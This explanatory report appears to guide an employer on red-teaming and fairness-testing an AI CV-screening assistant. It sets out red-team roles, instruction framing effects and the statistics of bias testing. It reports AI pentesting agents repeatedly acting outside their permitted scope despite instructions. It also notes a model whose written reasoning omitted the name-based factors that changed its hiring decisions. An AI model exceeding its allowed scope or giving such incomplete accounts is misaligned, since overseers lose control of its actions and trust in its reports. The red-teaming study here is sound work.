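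In a controlled experiment, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Automation*) paired 40 people by penetration-testing experience and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI coding agent. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical computer network. The network was not an AI system, so the results apply only indirectly to AI red teaming.

| | People without AI | People with AI | AI agent alone |
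|---|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Average valid findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Average severity score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Runs with a finding inside the internal network | 3 | 13 | 0 |
| Total actions outside the permitted scope | 8 | 505 | 73 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI had both more findings and a higher score. The agent alone found more than the average person with AI, but it never got beyond the outer part of the network, while people who worked with it often did. They intervened 1,131 times in all, most often to tell the agent what to do next.

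A tester without AI got the highest individual score, and testers without AI made 16 findings that nobody with AI made, including ten of high severity and one critical. An organisation that gave every tester the same AI tool might lose some of this variety. Yu and colleagues found that people's routes of attack tended to converge when they used the same model.

Most worryingly, 15 of the 20 people with AI went outside the permitted scope at least once, compared with two of those without. Four people accounted for 87% of the 505 out-of-scope actions, but the difference remained when the researchers excluded them. The people with AI were supervising it and had told it the limits, but this did not keep it within scope. If the employer used such an agent to test the CV-screening assistant, it should block the agent's access to the payroll system and real applicants' files in advance, because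 a written instruction to stay away might not work.

Agents can now also plan and run tests of AI systems. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe a Dreadnode product that takes a goal in plain language, chooses from more than 45 kinds of attack, runs them and reports the results. They say this reduces weeks of work to hours, mainly because testers no longer have to write code for each operation. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) examines 12 freely available agents designed to carry out security attacks without human help. Such tools make it much easier to repeat tests and try variations, but someone still has to choose the goal.

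### Can anyone compare the results?

In 2024, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* argued that red teaming was too inconsistent to support the claims made for it. Some of the exercises it examined used hand-picked experts, and others used paid crowdworkers, members of the public or language models. Crowdsourced testers usually had 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two developers reported six or seven months of testing before release. Testers short of time sometimes kept going back to the harm that was easiest to produce. Only half of the exercises had published examples of their findings, and there was no standard for reporting. The paper warned that using red teaming to answer every safety concern "verges on security theater", and listed questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise.

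Some of this has since become more uniform. Dheekonda and colleagues' agent automatically matches its findings to widely used frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, and OWASP's list of ten major risks for language-model applications. HarmBench, a public test suite released in 2024, gives researchers a common set of attacks and a common scoring method. The ISO and IEC project begun in 2025 is meant to add shared definitions. But two teams can test for the same named weakness in very different ways, and Bullwinkel and colleagues still considered standardisation an open question in 2025.

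Newer research shows how much a red-teaming exercise depends on its instructions alone. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that their instructions varied in 13 ways, including length, the harms they named and whether they gave examples. They then rewrote the instructions from five real exercises to make 45 versions. They gave each version to the same attacking model, which produced 100 attacks to use against each of five target models. The attack method and the scoring, both taken from HarmBench, stayed the same.

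Against one well-protected model, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions called for physical harm in general, but only 5.3% when they called for a method of making the poison ricin. A team that tested only the specific request would have thought the model much safer. Across all the models, changing the type of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the target model (1.31).

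Instructions that included examples had a success rate of 21.7%, compared with 14.4% for those without. This result is less certain because the examples came with particular templates. There were only five templates, so other differences between them might explain the gap. The experiment also used AI attackers, and people might respond differently to the same instructions.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that an attack success rate cannot be interpreted without the instructions behind it, and that exercises with different instructions are not comparable. The employer therefore cannot compare two vendors by the attack success rates in their brochures, but it can run the same test on both products, with the same CVs, instructions, number of attempts and definition of success. If it keeps those materials, it can repeat the test when the developer replaces the model.

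## Which roles spot unintended consequences

An unintended consequence is a harm that nobody planned for and that can happen without an attacker. CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) describes how Air Canada's customer service chatbot invented a refund policy for bereaved travellers, a customer relied on it, and the airline ended up in court. A security test could easily have missed this because nobody had broken into the system. An employee who handled refunds would probably have recognised the mistake at once.

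### What each role can notice

The table gives one plausible finding for each role in a review of the CV-screening assistant. One person can fill several roles.

| Role | Typical finding | When to involve them |
|---|---|---|
| Security engineer | A web link in a CV reaches the recruiter inside a trusted email | Design, before launch, and after software changes |
| Data scientist or statistician | Women score lower than men with similar experience, by more than chance would explain | Before launch, then at regular intervals |
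| Domain expert, such as a manager in the field | The assistant ranks a nurse with an expired licence above one with a valid licence | When the employer writes the scoring instructions, and before launch |
| User researcher | Recruiters open only the top ten CVs, so nobody reads the eleventh | Design and the first weeks of use |
| Linguist or regional expert | The assistant mistakes a foreign vocational qualification for a school certificate | Before launch, and before recruiting in a new country |
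| Psychologist | Recruiters who see the score first look for reasons to agree with it | Design and trials with recruiters |
| Lawyer | Rewarding unbroken employment may be unlawful because it mainly disadvantages women | Before the purchase and before launch |
| Privacy officer | The developer keeps rejected applicants' CVs for longer than the employer promised | Before the purchase, during use and at retirement |
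| Frontline operator, here a recruiter | The summaries keep leaving out part-time jobs | From the first trial onwards |
| Applicants | A blind applicant cannot use the upload page with a screen reader | Design, before launch, and through complaints during use |

A security engineer follows data through the system and checks what each part can access. A statistician looks for patterns in the scores, but needs someone to suggest which groups to compare.

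Domain experts can tell when a convincing answer is wrong. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop in which 46 people worked in groups of three to five, each with at least one clinician. The organisers asked them to try realistic clinical tasks and to assume that the user meant well. In about two hours, they found 32 prompts that led to potentially harmful answers. In one case, participants uploaded the same X-ray of a curved spine twice, labelled as before and after surgery, and the model reported a significant improvement. In another, a model had to choose between two patients for a liver transplant. It assumed a value for one patient's missing severity score and put the other patient first on that basis.

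Those models are now out of date, and many of the failures did not recur when the organisers repeated the prompts two to four months later. Every group also included a clinician, so the workshop cannot show how many of the failures engineers would have found alone. But expert judgment is still needed. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026) found that human reviewers of medical models caught failures that automated scoring could not reliably detect, particularly when fluent writing hid a missing safety step.

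User researchers watch what people do with a system's output, and psychologists study how it affects their judgment. Both roles matter for the CV-screening assistant, because the employer may be counting on recruiters to correct unfair scores. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which 528 people chose job candidates with advice from a simulated language model. According to HR Dive, a trade publication, people who received no AI advice or neutral advice chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. People's choices matched the AI's bias when it was moderate, towards either group, and were only slightly less biased than the AI when its bias was severe. A team that tested only the assistant's scores would not learn whether recruiters were passing the bias on.

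Linguists and regional experts notice when a system misunderstands a dialect, a qualification or a local insult. Microsoft wrote in SC Media that its red team members are fluent in 17 languages and know the cultures of their regions. Few employers could match that, but public exercises, such as one in Singapore, have recruited testers from several countries.

Lawyers and privacy officers look for harms that may not show in the output. A scoring rule can seem sensible to everyone in recruitment and still be unlawful. If a CV names a former manager as a referee, the privacy officer would ask whether that person knows the employer sends their details to an AI company.

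Recruiters use the assistant every day, so they may notice a recurring error before a statistician has enough data to confirm it. They can also get so used to working around a fault that they stop reporting it, which is a reason to ask them regularly.

Applicants and vendors may notice problems that a single employer cannot see. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* describes a study of 3.4 million people who applied to 150 employers, all of which used one vendor's hiring AI. The researchers found that such tools increase racial bias and shut the same people out wherever they apply. Each employer could see only its own rejections, but an applicant turned down ten times might suspect a pattern, and the vendor would have the data to check.

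### Microsoft's test with distressed users

Microsoft's AI red team needed expertise from outside security when it tested how chatbots respond to users in distress. A security engineer can check whether a chatbot has disclosed a password, but would find it much harder to judge whether a reply to a grieving or suicidal person is helpful or dangerous. The harm may also build up over a long conversation in which no single reply breaks a rule.

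Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore drew on experts in psychology, sociology and medicine when writing guidelines for these tests. They do not report how the chatbots performed, so it is hard to tell how much the experts improved the testing. Microsoft evidently found this kind of expertise useful, because by June 2026 its red team included a psychologist, a linguist and a bioweapons specialist, according to CSO Online.

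The CV-screening assistant does not talk to applicants. If the employer later used it to explain rejections to them, the same problem would arise, and the employer would need advice from someone who understands how people react to rejection.

### Looking for harms nobody has listed

Even a well-chosen group of reviewers can miss important harms. A premortem, a method popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, can help. The participants imagine that the project has already failed badly, and each writes down reasons why before anyone speaks. Writing separately keeps the most senior person from steering everyone else's answers. Treating the failure as certain also lets people voice doubts without seeming disloyal.

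The organiser might say that a year has passed and the employer has switched off the assistant. The lawyer might write that rejected applicants sued, and the engineer might write that the developer replaced the model overnight and all the scores changed. A recruiter might describe a failure that involved no attack or obvious mistake, in which applicants learned what the assistant rewards and every CV used the same phrases, making the scores meaningless.

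Another method, harm mapping, starts by listing everyone the system affects, including people who never use it. For each group, the team records what they could lose, how that might happen and how the organisation would find out. A map for the assistant would include applicants, recruiters, referees named in CVs, and people who decide not to apply because they have heard a machine will judge them. If the team cannot say how it would find out about a harm, it needs a new check or a way for people to complain.

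The team should then compare its map with records of real incidents, because experts miss some risks. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that developers list when they publish models, the risks discussed in academic work, and the risks recorded in a database of 869 incidents. Malicious use, such as fraud, accounted for 22% of the incidents but only 4% of developers' mentions and 17% of researchers'. Bias made up 44% of developers' mentions and 27% of incidents. Researchers gave much more attention to broad social and environmental harms, at 18% compared with 4%.

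These percentages are a rough guide because developers often copy their risk statements from one model to the next, and the incidents come from news reports, which tend to cover sudden, visible harms. A database built from those reports would probably never include a slow loss of recruiters' skills.

### Questions from inception to retirement

Majumdar and colleagues think red teaming has narrowed to finding flaws in models. They want it to go back to challenging an organisation's assumptions, and to start before anyone builds anything. A team that waits for a finished product can no longer easily ask whether the product was a good idea. Majumdar and colleagues also want teams to consider later effects on users' behaviour, jobs and society, as well as immediate output such as a biased answer.

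They divide a system's life into seven stages and suggest what a team should examine at each. The last column applies their suggestions to the assistant.

| Stage | What to examine | A question about the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Whether the problem needs AI, and what the system must never do | Would a shorter application form save as much time? |
| Design | How people might game the system or trust it too much | Does a score of 74 look more exact than it is? |
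| Data | Whom the data underrepresents, and who can reach it | Did the employer try out its instructions only on CVs from past recruits? |
| Development | Weaknesses that come from outside components, settings or working practices | Who can edit the scoring instructions, and does anyone record the changes? |
| Deployment | Heavy use, failed updates and unexpected behaviour by users | If the model stops responding on the closing date, what happens to late applicants? |
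| Maintenance | Gradual decline, growing bias and alerts that staff ignore | Do the same CVs still get the same scores after a model update? |
| Retirement | Leftover data, and work that depended on the system | Who deletes the scores, and can recruiters still sort applications without them? |

Some evidence supports their complaint. CSO Online reported in 2026 that testing only the model was still one of the most common mistakes among organisations new to the work, and red teamers at outsourcing firms interviewed for *Organization Matters* described their job mainly as finding technical risks. The complaint applies less to Microsoft and NVIDIA, which already examine the surrounding software as well.

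The larger weakness is that Majumdar and colleagues do not test their framework. They offer no comparison showing that a team working through all seven stages finds more harms than one that tests the finished system thoroughly. They acknowledge that coordinating so many people would be difficult. A red team that covered all seven stages would also take over much of the review board's work. For the assistant, it would make sense for the board to ask the questions about inception and retirement and for the red team to test the stages in between.

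### Do testers' backgrounds change what they find?

There is stronger evidence that people's backgrounds affect what they consider harmful than that backgrounds affect what they can make a system do. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment that tested both. In it, 225 people attacked a Google language model, and 286 people, many of them also attackers, judged the resulting conversations. Some attackers had to make the model produce hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group. The design assigned half of these attacks to members of that group and half to outsiders.

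The study found no evidence that members of the group were more successful attackers than outsiders. But members judged that the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Judges who belonged to the group more often flagged indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes, while outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark. When two judges disagreed strongly, a third read their reasons before giving a verdict. This procedure would suit a review board whose members disagree.

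Newer research on images found similarly modest differences. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity to rate 1,000 AI-generated images together with their prompts. A woman's rating of harm to herself had a 55% chance of being higher than a man's rating of harm to himself, where 50% would mean no difference. The chance that a Black rater's score was higher than a White rater's was 57%. Age made almost no difference. *Just a strange pic* (2025) also found that women gave AI images higher harm scores on average, and their scores still differed from men's after the researchers removed sexual and gender-related images.

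Small differences between raters can change a small panel's decision. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters. Of the 450 bias-related images, panels of Black, Latino or South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 that a panel drawn from all the other raters would probably have passed. Raters trained in safety policy and two automated classifiers also missed many images that the diverse raters considered biased. However, the researchers had chosen images that divided earlier raters, so disagreement over ordinary output would probably be smaller. They also did not know the trained raters' backgrounds, so they could not separate the effect of background from that of training.

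Personal experience may be most useful for suggesting what to test. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) worked with 20 students and graduates of regional South Korean universities, whom employers often regard as inferior to graduates of universities in Seoul. Given 45 minutes each, the participants made 82 attempts in total to get chatbots to express this prejudice, and judged 52 successful. One participant imagined an interview panel mocking a candidate's dialect. Another, a private tutor, used what older students had said about parents who wanted tutors only from prestigious universities.

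A statistician who compared the CV-screening assistant's scores by sex and ethnicity would not find this kind of prejudice. But Kim and colleagues had no comparison group of outsiders, and the participants judged their own success, so the study cannot show that the participants did better than outsiders would have.

The work also sharply increased participants' distress. Afterward, they thought others regarded their group less favorably, although their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. The researchers were worried enough by five participants' reactions to recommend further support. This happened even though the researchers had screened out applicants at risk of trauma, monitored participants for distress and let anyone stop with full pay. An employer that asks people to test for prejudice against themselves should offer at least the same protection.

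Recruiting such people may achieve little if their instructions prevent them from using what they know. Feffer and colleagues point out that instructions limit which harms an exercise can uncover. In their simulations with AI attackers, attacks succeeded less often when the instructions included an explicit definition of harm. This is another reason to leave some time for unplanned testing.

### What experts and diverse teams can miss

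Experts may test a system in ways its users never would, and spend little time on requests that often go wrong for users. Weidinger and colleagues sorted conversations from three red-teaming exercises by topic and compared them with conversations in which real users had reported bad behaviour. Requests for advice and recommendations made up 30% of the users' conversations but less than 1% of the red teams'. The exercises' instructions explain part of the gap, because they directed testers to particular harms, and differences in writing style may also have affected the sorting.

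Medical testing has a similar gap. *MedRiskEval* (2025) notes that earlier medical red teams, including one with 80 clinicians, trainees and engineers, tested only from the expert's perspective. A patient may leave out a symptom that a doctor would always mention, or follow advice that a doctor would question. Balazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their participants' scenarios may not match how people use the models in practice. For the CV-screening assistant, the best remedy would be to study real uploads, recruiters' habits and complaints, with suitable privacy protection.

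Even a diverse team does not represent the views of everyone who shares its members' backgrounds. In the study by Rastogi and colleagues, agreement across all raters was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Most groups agreed among themselves only slightly more than with outsiders. The largest exception was Black raters aged 18 to 27, whose agreement with each other was almost 40% higher than their agreement with everyone else. One woman on a review board therefore cannot say what women in general would think of the assistant, and it would be unfair to expect her to.

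Some people are also hard to recruit. Weidinger and colleagues could not find as many non-binary participants, or Asian and Hispanic men, as they wanted. *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)* (2024) distinguishes experts in a subject from people with direct experience of it, but leaves open how many of each a project needs, who decides, and what to do when the two groups disagree. An employer will have to answer these questions itself, and should record its reasons so that others can challenge them.

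### The smallest workable team

Nobody seems to have tested how small a team can be and still work. The groups of three to five at the medical workshop found failures in an afternoon, but there were 12 groups. For a small employer with one fairly simple AI system, three people are probably the minimum:

- A recruiter who will use the assistant knows what a good application looks like and how colleagues will treat the ranked list.
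- An IT employee or contractor can run repeated tests and check what the software is able to reach.
- A manager from outside recruitment, ideally the one responsible for data protection, can delay the launch or cancel it.

The team would need to hire some outside help. A statistician could plan the comparison of scores in a day or two, and an employment lawyer could read the scoring instructions and the vendor's contract. The employer should also pay a few job seekers to try the upload page and comment on the process. These job seekers might include someone returning from a career break, someone with foreign qualifications and someone who uses a screen reader.

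The three could hold a premortem and draw a harm map in one afternoon, before the employer signs the contract. They should review the assistant before launch and after each model update, and also meet at least every few months to read complaints and repeat the tests. If the employer starts recruiting in another language, they will need someone who speaks it. If no manager is willing to block the launch, the employer would be safer using the assistant only to extract text from CVs and leaving the ranking to its recruiters.

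## How teams test for unfair treatment

A fairness test compares how a system treats people from different groups. A team can compare results for real applicants, but then it cannot easily separate bias in the system from real differences between the applicants. A paired test avoids this problem by comparing the outcomes of two cases that are identical except for a sign of group membership, such as a name. But its applicants are invented, so it may miss problems that only real applicants run into. An employer testing the CV-screening assistant should use both methods.

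### Setting up the test

The team first chooses which groups to compare. The obvious choices are groups protected by discrimination law, such as those defined by sex, ethnicity, age or disability. The team may find others in the harm map, such as people returning from a career break.

The team then chooses an outcome to measure, and this choice can reverse the conclusion. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), some models were up to three times more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same CV. Yet the models recommended lower pay for women, in some cases about 89 cents for every dollar offered to a man. For the assistant, the best main outcome is probably whether a CV reaches the top ten, because recruiters may read no further. The team should count a CV blocked by a security filter as rejected, since filters can also affect groups unequally.

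Next, the team builds the test cases. It needs many names for each group, because any single name may also suggest a person's age or class. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) used at least 670 full names per group and added other signs, such as membership of a society. When they asked four models to identify the applicants' ethnic groups, the models recognised only 48% of the Native American versions and 8% of the White ones. The models mostly answered that they could not tell. A team that doesn't check whether a model can identify the groups might report that it treats them equally when it never detected the difference.

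Test cases for a hiring system should include applicants who are not qualified for the job. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, point out in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026) that a system could pass a test of only qualified applicants by raising the score of everyone with a certain kind of name. Unqualified applicants with those names would then wrongly get interviews.

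Yashwant and colleagues rank each version of a CV only against other CVs of the same version. If a system took five points off every woman's score, the women would keep their order among themselves and the shortlist would not change. Only the comparison of scores would reveal the penalty. An employer copying this method would do better to place each altered CV among ordinary ones and see whether it loses its place. The versions also change several things at once, such as sex, age and distance from work, so a gap would not show which one mattered.

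The team runs each case several times. The variation between identical runs shows how much the results for two names could differ by chance.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A selection rate is the share of a group's members who receive the favourable outcome. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, which comes from US federal guidelines of 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination.

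Suppose 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women advance to an interview. The selection rates are 50% and 38%, so the impact ratio is 0.38 ÷ 0.50 = 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule because it is below 0.8. To check whether the gap might be due to chance, a statistician divides it, 12 percentage points, by its standard error, the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce, which here is about 7 points. The result, called z, is about 1.7. This is below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level, which means that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large less than one time in 20. In this example, chance alone would produce such a gap about one time in 11.

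If there were 1,000 applicants in each group and the same percentages advanced, the ratio would still be 0.76, but the standard error would fall to about 2.2 points and z would rise to about 5.4, which makes chance a very unlikely explanation.

The ratio measures the size of a gap, and z measures how hard the gap is to explain by chance, so the team needs both. A statistically insignificant result from 100 applicants per group does not rule out unfair treatment by the assistant. With 100,000 applicants per group, a gap between 50% and 49% would be highly significant, although the ratio would be 0.98.

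### A paired test of 500 CVs

Now suppose the team sends the assistant 500 CVs, each once under name A and once under name B, and records which ones advance:

| | Advances under name B | Rejected under name B |
|---|---|---|
| Advances under name A | 170 | 30 |
| Rejected under name A | 12 | 288 |

In total, 200 CVs advance under name A and 182 under name B. The impact ratio is 182 ÷ 200 = 0.91, well above four fifths (0.8).

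McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes-or-no results, finds a problem all the same. It ignores the 458 CVs that got the same answer under both names and looks at the 42 that did not. If the name made no difference, about half of these should favour each name. In fact 30 favour A and 12 favour B. McNemar's statistic is the square of the difference between these numbers, divided by their sum:

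(30 − 12)² ÷ (30 + 12) = 324 ÷ 42 ≈ 7.7

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce a value of 7.7 or more about once in 180 tests. A more cautious version of the test subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. This gives 6.9, which is still significant.

If the team had treated the two sets of results as coming from different applicants, z would have been only about 1.2 and they would have missed the bias. Pairing works better because it compares each CV with itself, which removes the effect of differences in quality between CVs. Choosing CVs near the cut-off also helps, since an outstanding or hopeless applicant will get the same answer under any name.

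### Microsoft's test of an image generator

Microsoft's AI red team tested an image generator for gender bias by running each prompt 50 times and labelling the results by hand. One prompt asked for a secretary standing and talking to a seated boss in a conference room. Bullwinkel and colleagues published four of the images but no counts, so readers cannot tell how strong the bias was.

Fifty images are enough to find a strong bias. If a generator were equally likely to draw a boss as a man or a woman, a set of 50 images would contain between 18 and 32 male bosses about 97% of the time. A set with 45 would be clear evidence of a preference for men.

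A sample of 50 bosses is too small for fine comparisons. The margin of error can be as large as 14 percentage points either way, and two generators would have to differ by about 20 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Even if none of the 50 bosses were women, the true share of women could be almost 6%. The result also applies only to that prompt, since a different office scene might give a different result.

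Labelling by hand adds some uncertainty, because a tester has to guess gender from appearance. Having two people label the images separately would help. The team must also decide what counts as a fair result. Some people would expect half the bosses to be women, and others would expect the share found in real offices.

### What experiments on hiring have found

Recent experiments on language models do not all find bias in the same direction. The largest comparison of models, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), asked 14 models whether to call back invented applicants for 6,006 real entry-level jobs in the United States. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or White.

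GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, advanced only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. An earlier field experiment found a slightly smaller gap of 1.6 points among large US employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, and the other four showed no significant gap.

The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while 10 of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or gender. The apparent change over time depends heavily on one old model, but the newer models differ enough from each other to justify repeating a fairness test whenever the developer replaces the model.

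To test salary estimates, Keita and colleagues took 2,484 CVs and made 12 versions of each, one for every combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. Five older models estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The male versions got average estimates 1% to 3% higher in all ten combinations of model and role.

The male and female versions also differed in their descriptive wording. A man might be described as "decisive" and a woman as "empathetic", so the applicant's apparent gender might not explain the whole gap. To separate the two effects, the researchers took 300 of the CVs and combined each kind of name, title and pronoun with each kind of wording. The masculine wording raised salaries in all eight combinations of model and role tested, while the male name, title and pronouns made a significant difference in only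 four.

A comparison of groups can also miss arbitrary treatment of individuals. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million CV summaries. The models summarised each CV twice under each of eight names, which signalled four ethnic groups and two genders. Each summary ended with a sentence assessing how well the applicant fitted the job. Two of the models then rated the applicants.

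When GPT-4o mini rated applicants from their CVs, its scores differed between groups. These differences almost disappeared when it was given only the last sentence of the summary, but changing the applicant's name then reversed a pass or fail decision in 8.8% of comparisons, up from 5.6% with the CVs. No group consistently gained or lost, so an ordinary fairness test would have found no problem. With the full summary, the reversal rate was 4.4%, so the main danger seems to be acting on a one-line verdict.

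Most of the summaries whose wording changed sharply with the name also changed sharply on a second run with the same name. The employer could therefore find many of these cases by running each CV twice and sending it to a recruiter if the two summaries differed widely, without knowing anything about the applicant's group.

### Conditions that widen the gap

A model that passes a simple test can fail a more realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models CVs under different names and told them not to discriminate. In a simple setting, this instruction kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero. When they added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in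 favour of Black and female applicants. For one model, Mistral Small, the gap between Black and White applicants grew from 2 points to 11.

The effect was hard to predict. Given Meta's company description and told to answer only yes or no, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps disappeared when the models explained their reasoning first, and returned when the researchers also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description was the cause, but the gaps were about as large after they removed it.

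Realistic context can reveal bias that a simple test misses, at least in these models. The experiment still differed from real hiring, as it used information technology CVs and usually left out a detailed job description. Gao and colleagues also found bias with simple tests, using short prompts and no instruction against discrimination. But their prompts didn't describe company culture, so GPT-5.4 mini's good result might not hold in a real product. The employer should test the assistant with its own job descriptions and scoring instructions, exactly as recruiters will use them.

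Removing names from CVs may not prevent racial bias. Karvonen and Marks also tested CVs without names, adding membership of a university's alumni network. Some models favoured applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The gap shrank when the researchers suppressed the models' internal representation of race, which suggests that race was at least part of the reason. The universities may also differ in other ways, such as prestige.

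Reading a model's explanations can't replace testing. Researchers examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name suggested a different race or gender, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

The job advertisement can also affect how a model scores candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models that anyone can download. Advertisements that stressed assertiveness lowered the scores of female candidates, and wording that stressed cooperation partly reversed the effect. Wording that hinted at excluding some groups lowered the scores of non-White candidates. These effects came mainly from labels that stated the candidate's group outright, which few real CVs do, so they may be weaker in practice. Rewriting one advertisement in several styles and comparing the results would still take the employer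 little effort.

Teams can automate part of this search. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model read 30 sample applications and suggest details that might affect a decision. The model then wrote pairs of applications with and without each detail, and a second check removed details whose pairs also differed in other ways. The researchers ran McNemar's test on increasingly large samples and dropped unpromising details early.

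Across seven models, the search found hiring gaps of about 3 to 5 points, and every racial or gender gap favoured Black or female applicants. It also found that one model, QwQ-32B, favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description did not mention languages. A standard test would probably not have included this.

These results do not independently confirm those of Karvonen and Marks, because both experiments used the same CVs. The search also covered only one job, software engineer, and could find only influences that the first model suggested. It excluded any influence that a model openly gave as a reason, because the researchers were looking for hidden ones. An employer should test for both kinds, because an applicant can lose a job to either just as easily.

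### Intersecting groups

A test that compares men with women, and then Black applicants with White ones, can miss a problem that affects only some combinations. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups:

| | Men who advance | Women who advance |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Black applicants | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

Men and women both advance at a rate of 40%, as do Black and White applicants, so the impact ratios for sex and race are both 1. But White women and Black men advance only 0.6 times as often as Black women and White men.

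Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by An and colleagues on about 361,000 CVs, in which a GPT model gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) also cites studies in which people in several disadvantaged groups fared worse than those in only one. Newer results in favour of Black and female applicants show that a team should not assume in advance which groups a model will favour.

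Testing every combination makes false alarms more likely. Twelve groups, as in Keita's experiment, form 66 pairs. Even if the system treated all the groups equally, testing each pair at the 5% level would flag about three by chance. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, but this makes small real gaps harder to find. The team can limit the problem by naming the few combinations that matter most before it starts, and by running a fresh test on anything unexpected.

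### Missing information about applicants

To compare real applicants, the employer has to know which groups they belong to. It can ask, but some people will not answer, and those who distrust the process may be the least likely to. The answers should stay out of the file the assistant reads.

If employers guess gender from names, wrong guesses tend to make a gap look smaller. In the earlier example, 50% of men and 38% of women advance. If one in five people in each guessed group really belonged to the other, the measured rates would be 47.6% and 40.4%. The impact ratio would rise from 0.76 to 0.85, and the assistant would appear to pass the four-fifths rule only because of the wrong guesses.

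A model can discriminate even when the team collects no demographic information, because it can infer group membership from details such as a university or a society. A paired test is the best way to check for this without personal data, because the team assigns the names itself. However, it shows only how the assistant reacts to the details the team changes, not how real groups fare overall. For example, if the scoring instructions reward unbroken employment, changing only the name on a CV will not reveal the effect on mothers. The team would also have to add a career break.

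US employers may soon have less reason to collect demographic data. In July 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against job discrimination, proposed ending its long-standing reporting requirements, including the requirement that large companies report the sex and ethnicity of their workforce (EEOC, 2026). Those reports cover only employees, so they would not show which applicants were rejected.

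### When fairness measures conflict

A system can pass one fairness measure and fail another. Yashwant and colleagues tried nine measures on 100 invented candidates and nine altered versions of their CVs. The scores and shortlists stayed within the limits the researchers had set, but a measure of how far candidates moved in the ranking gave borderline results. A measure of ranking quality also gave borderline results, in one case for the unaltered CVs. Teams therefore have reason to use more than one measure and to check how each behaves when nothing has changed.

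Some conflicts between fairness measures are unavoidable because the measures define fairness differently. Equal selection rates require the same share of each group to advance. Equal opportunity requires the same share of each group's *qualified* members to advance. Equalized odds also requires the same share of each group's unqualified members to advance.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. The table compares three ways of choosing 100 people:

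| | Men who advance | Women who advance | Impact ratio | Qualified men and women who advance | Share of advancing men and women who are qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose exactly the qualified people | 60 | 40 | 0.67 | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% |
| Equalise selection rates | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 83% and 100% | 100% and 80% |
| Make errors at the same rate for both groups | 56 | 44 | 0.79 | 80% and 80% | 86% and 73% |

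Advancing every qualified person and no one else satisfies equalized odds but fails the four-fifths rule. Equal selection rates require rejecting ten qualified men and advancing ten unqualified women. In the last row, the system advances 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified in each group, which meets equalized odds. But a woman who advances is less likely to be qualified than a man who does, so recruiters may come to trust the assistant's judgment of women less. When the groups differ in how many members are qualified, no imperfect system of this kind can make all these figures equal.

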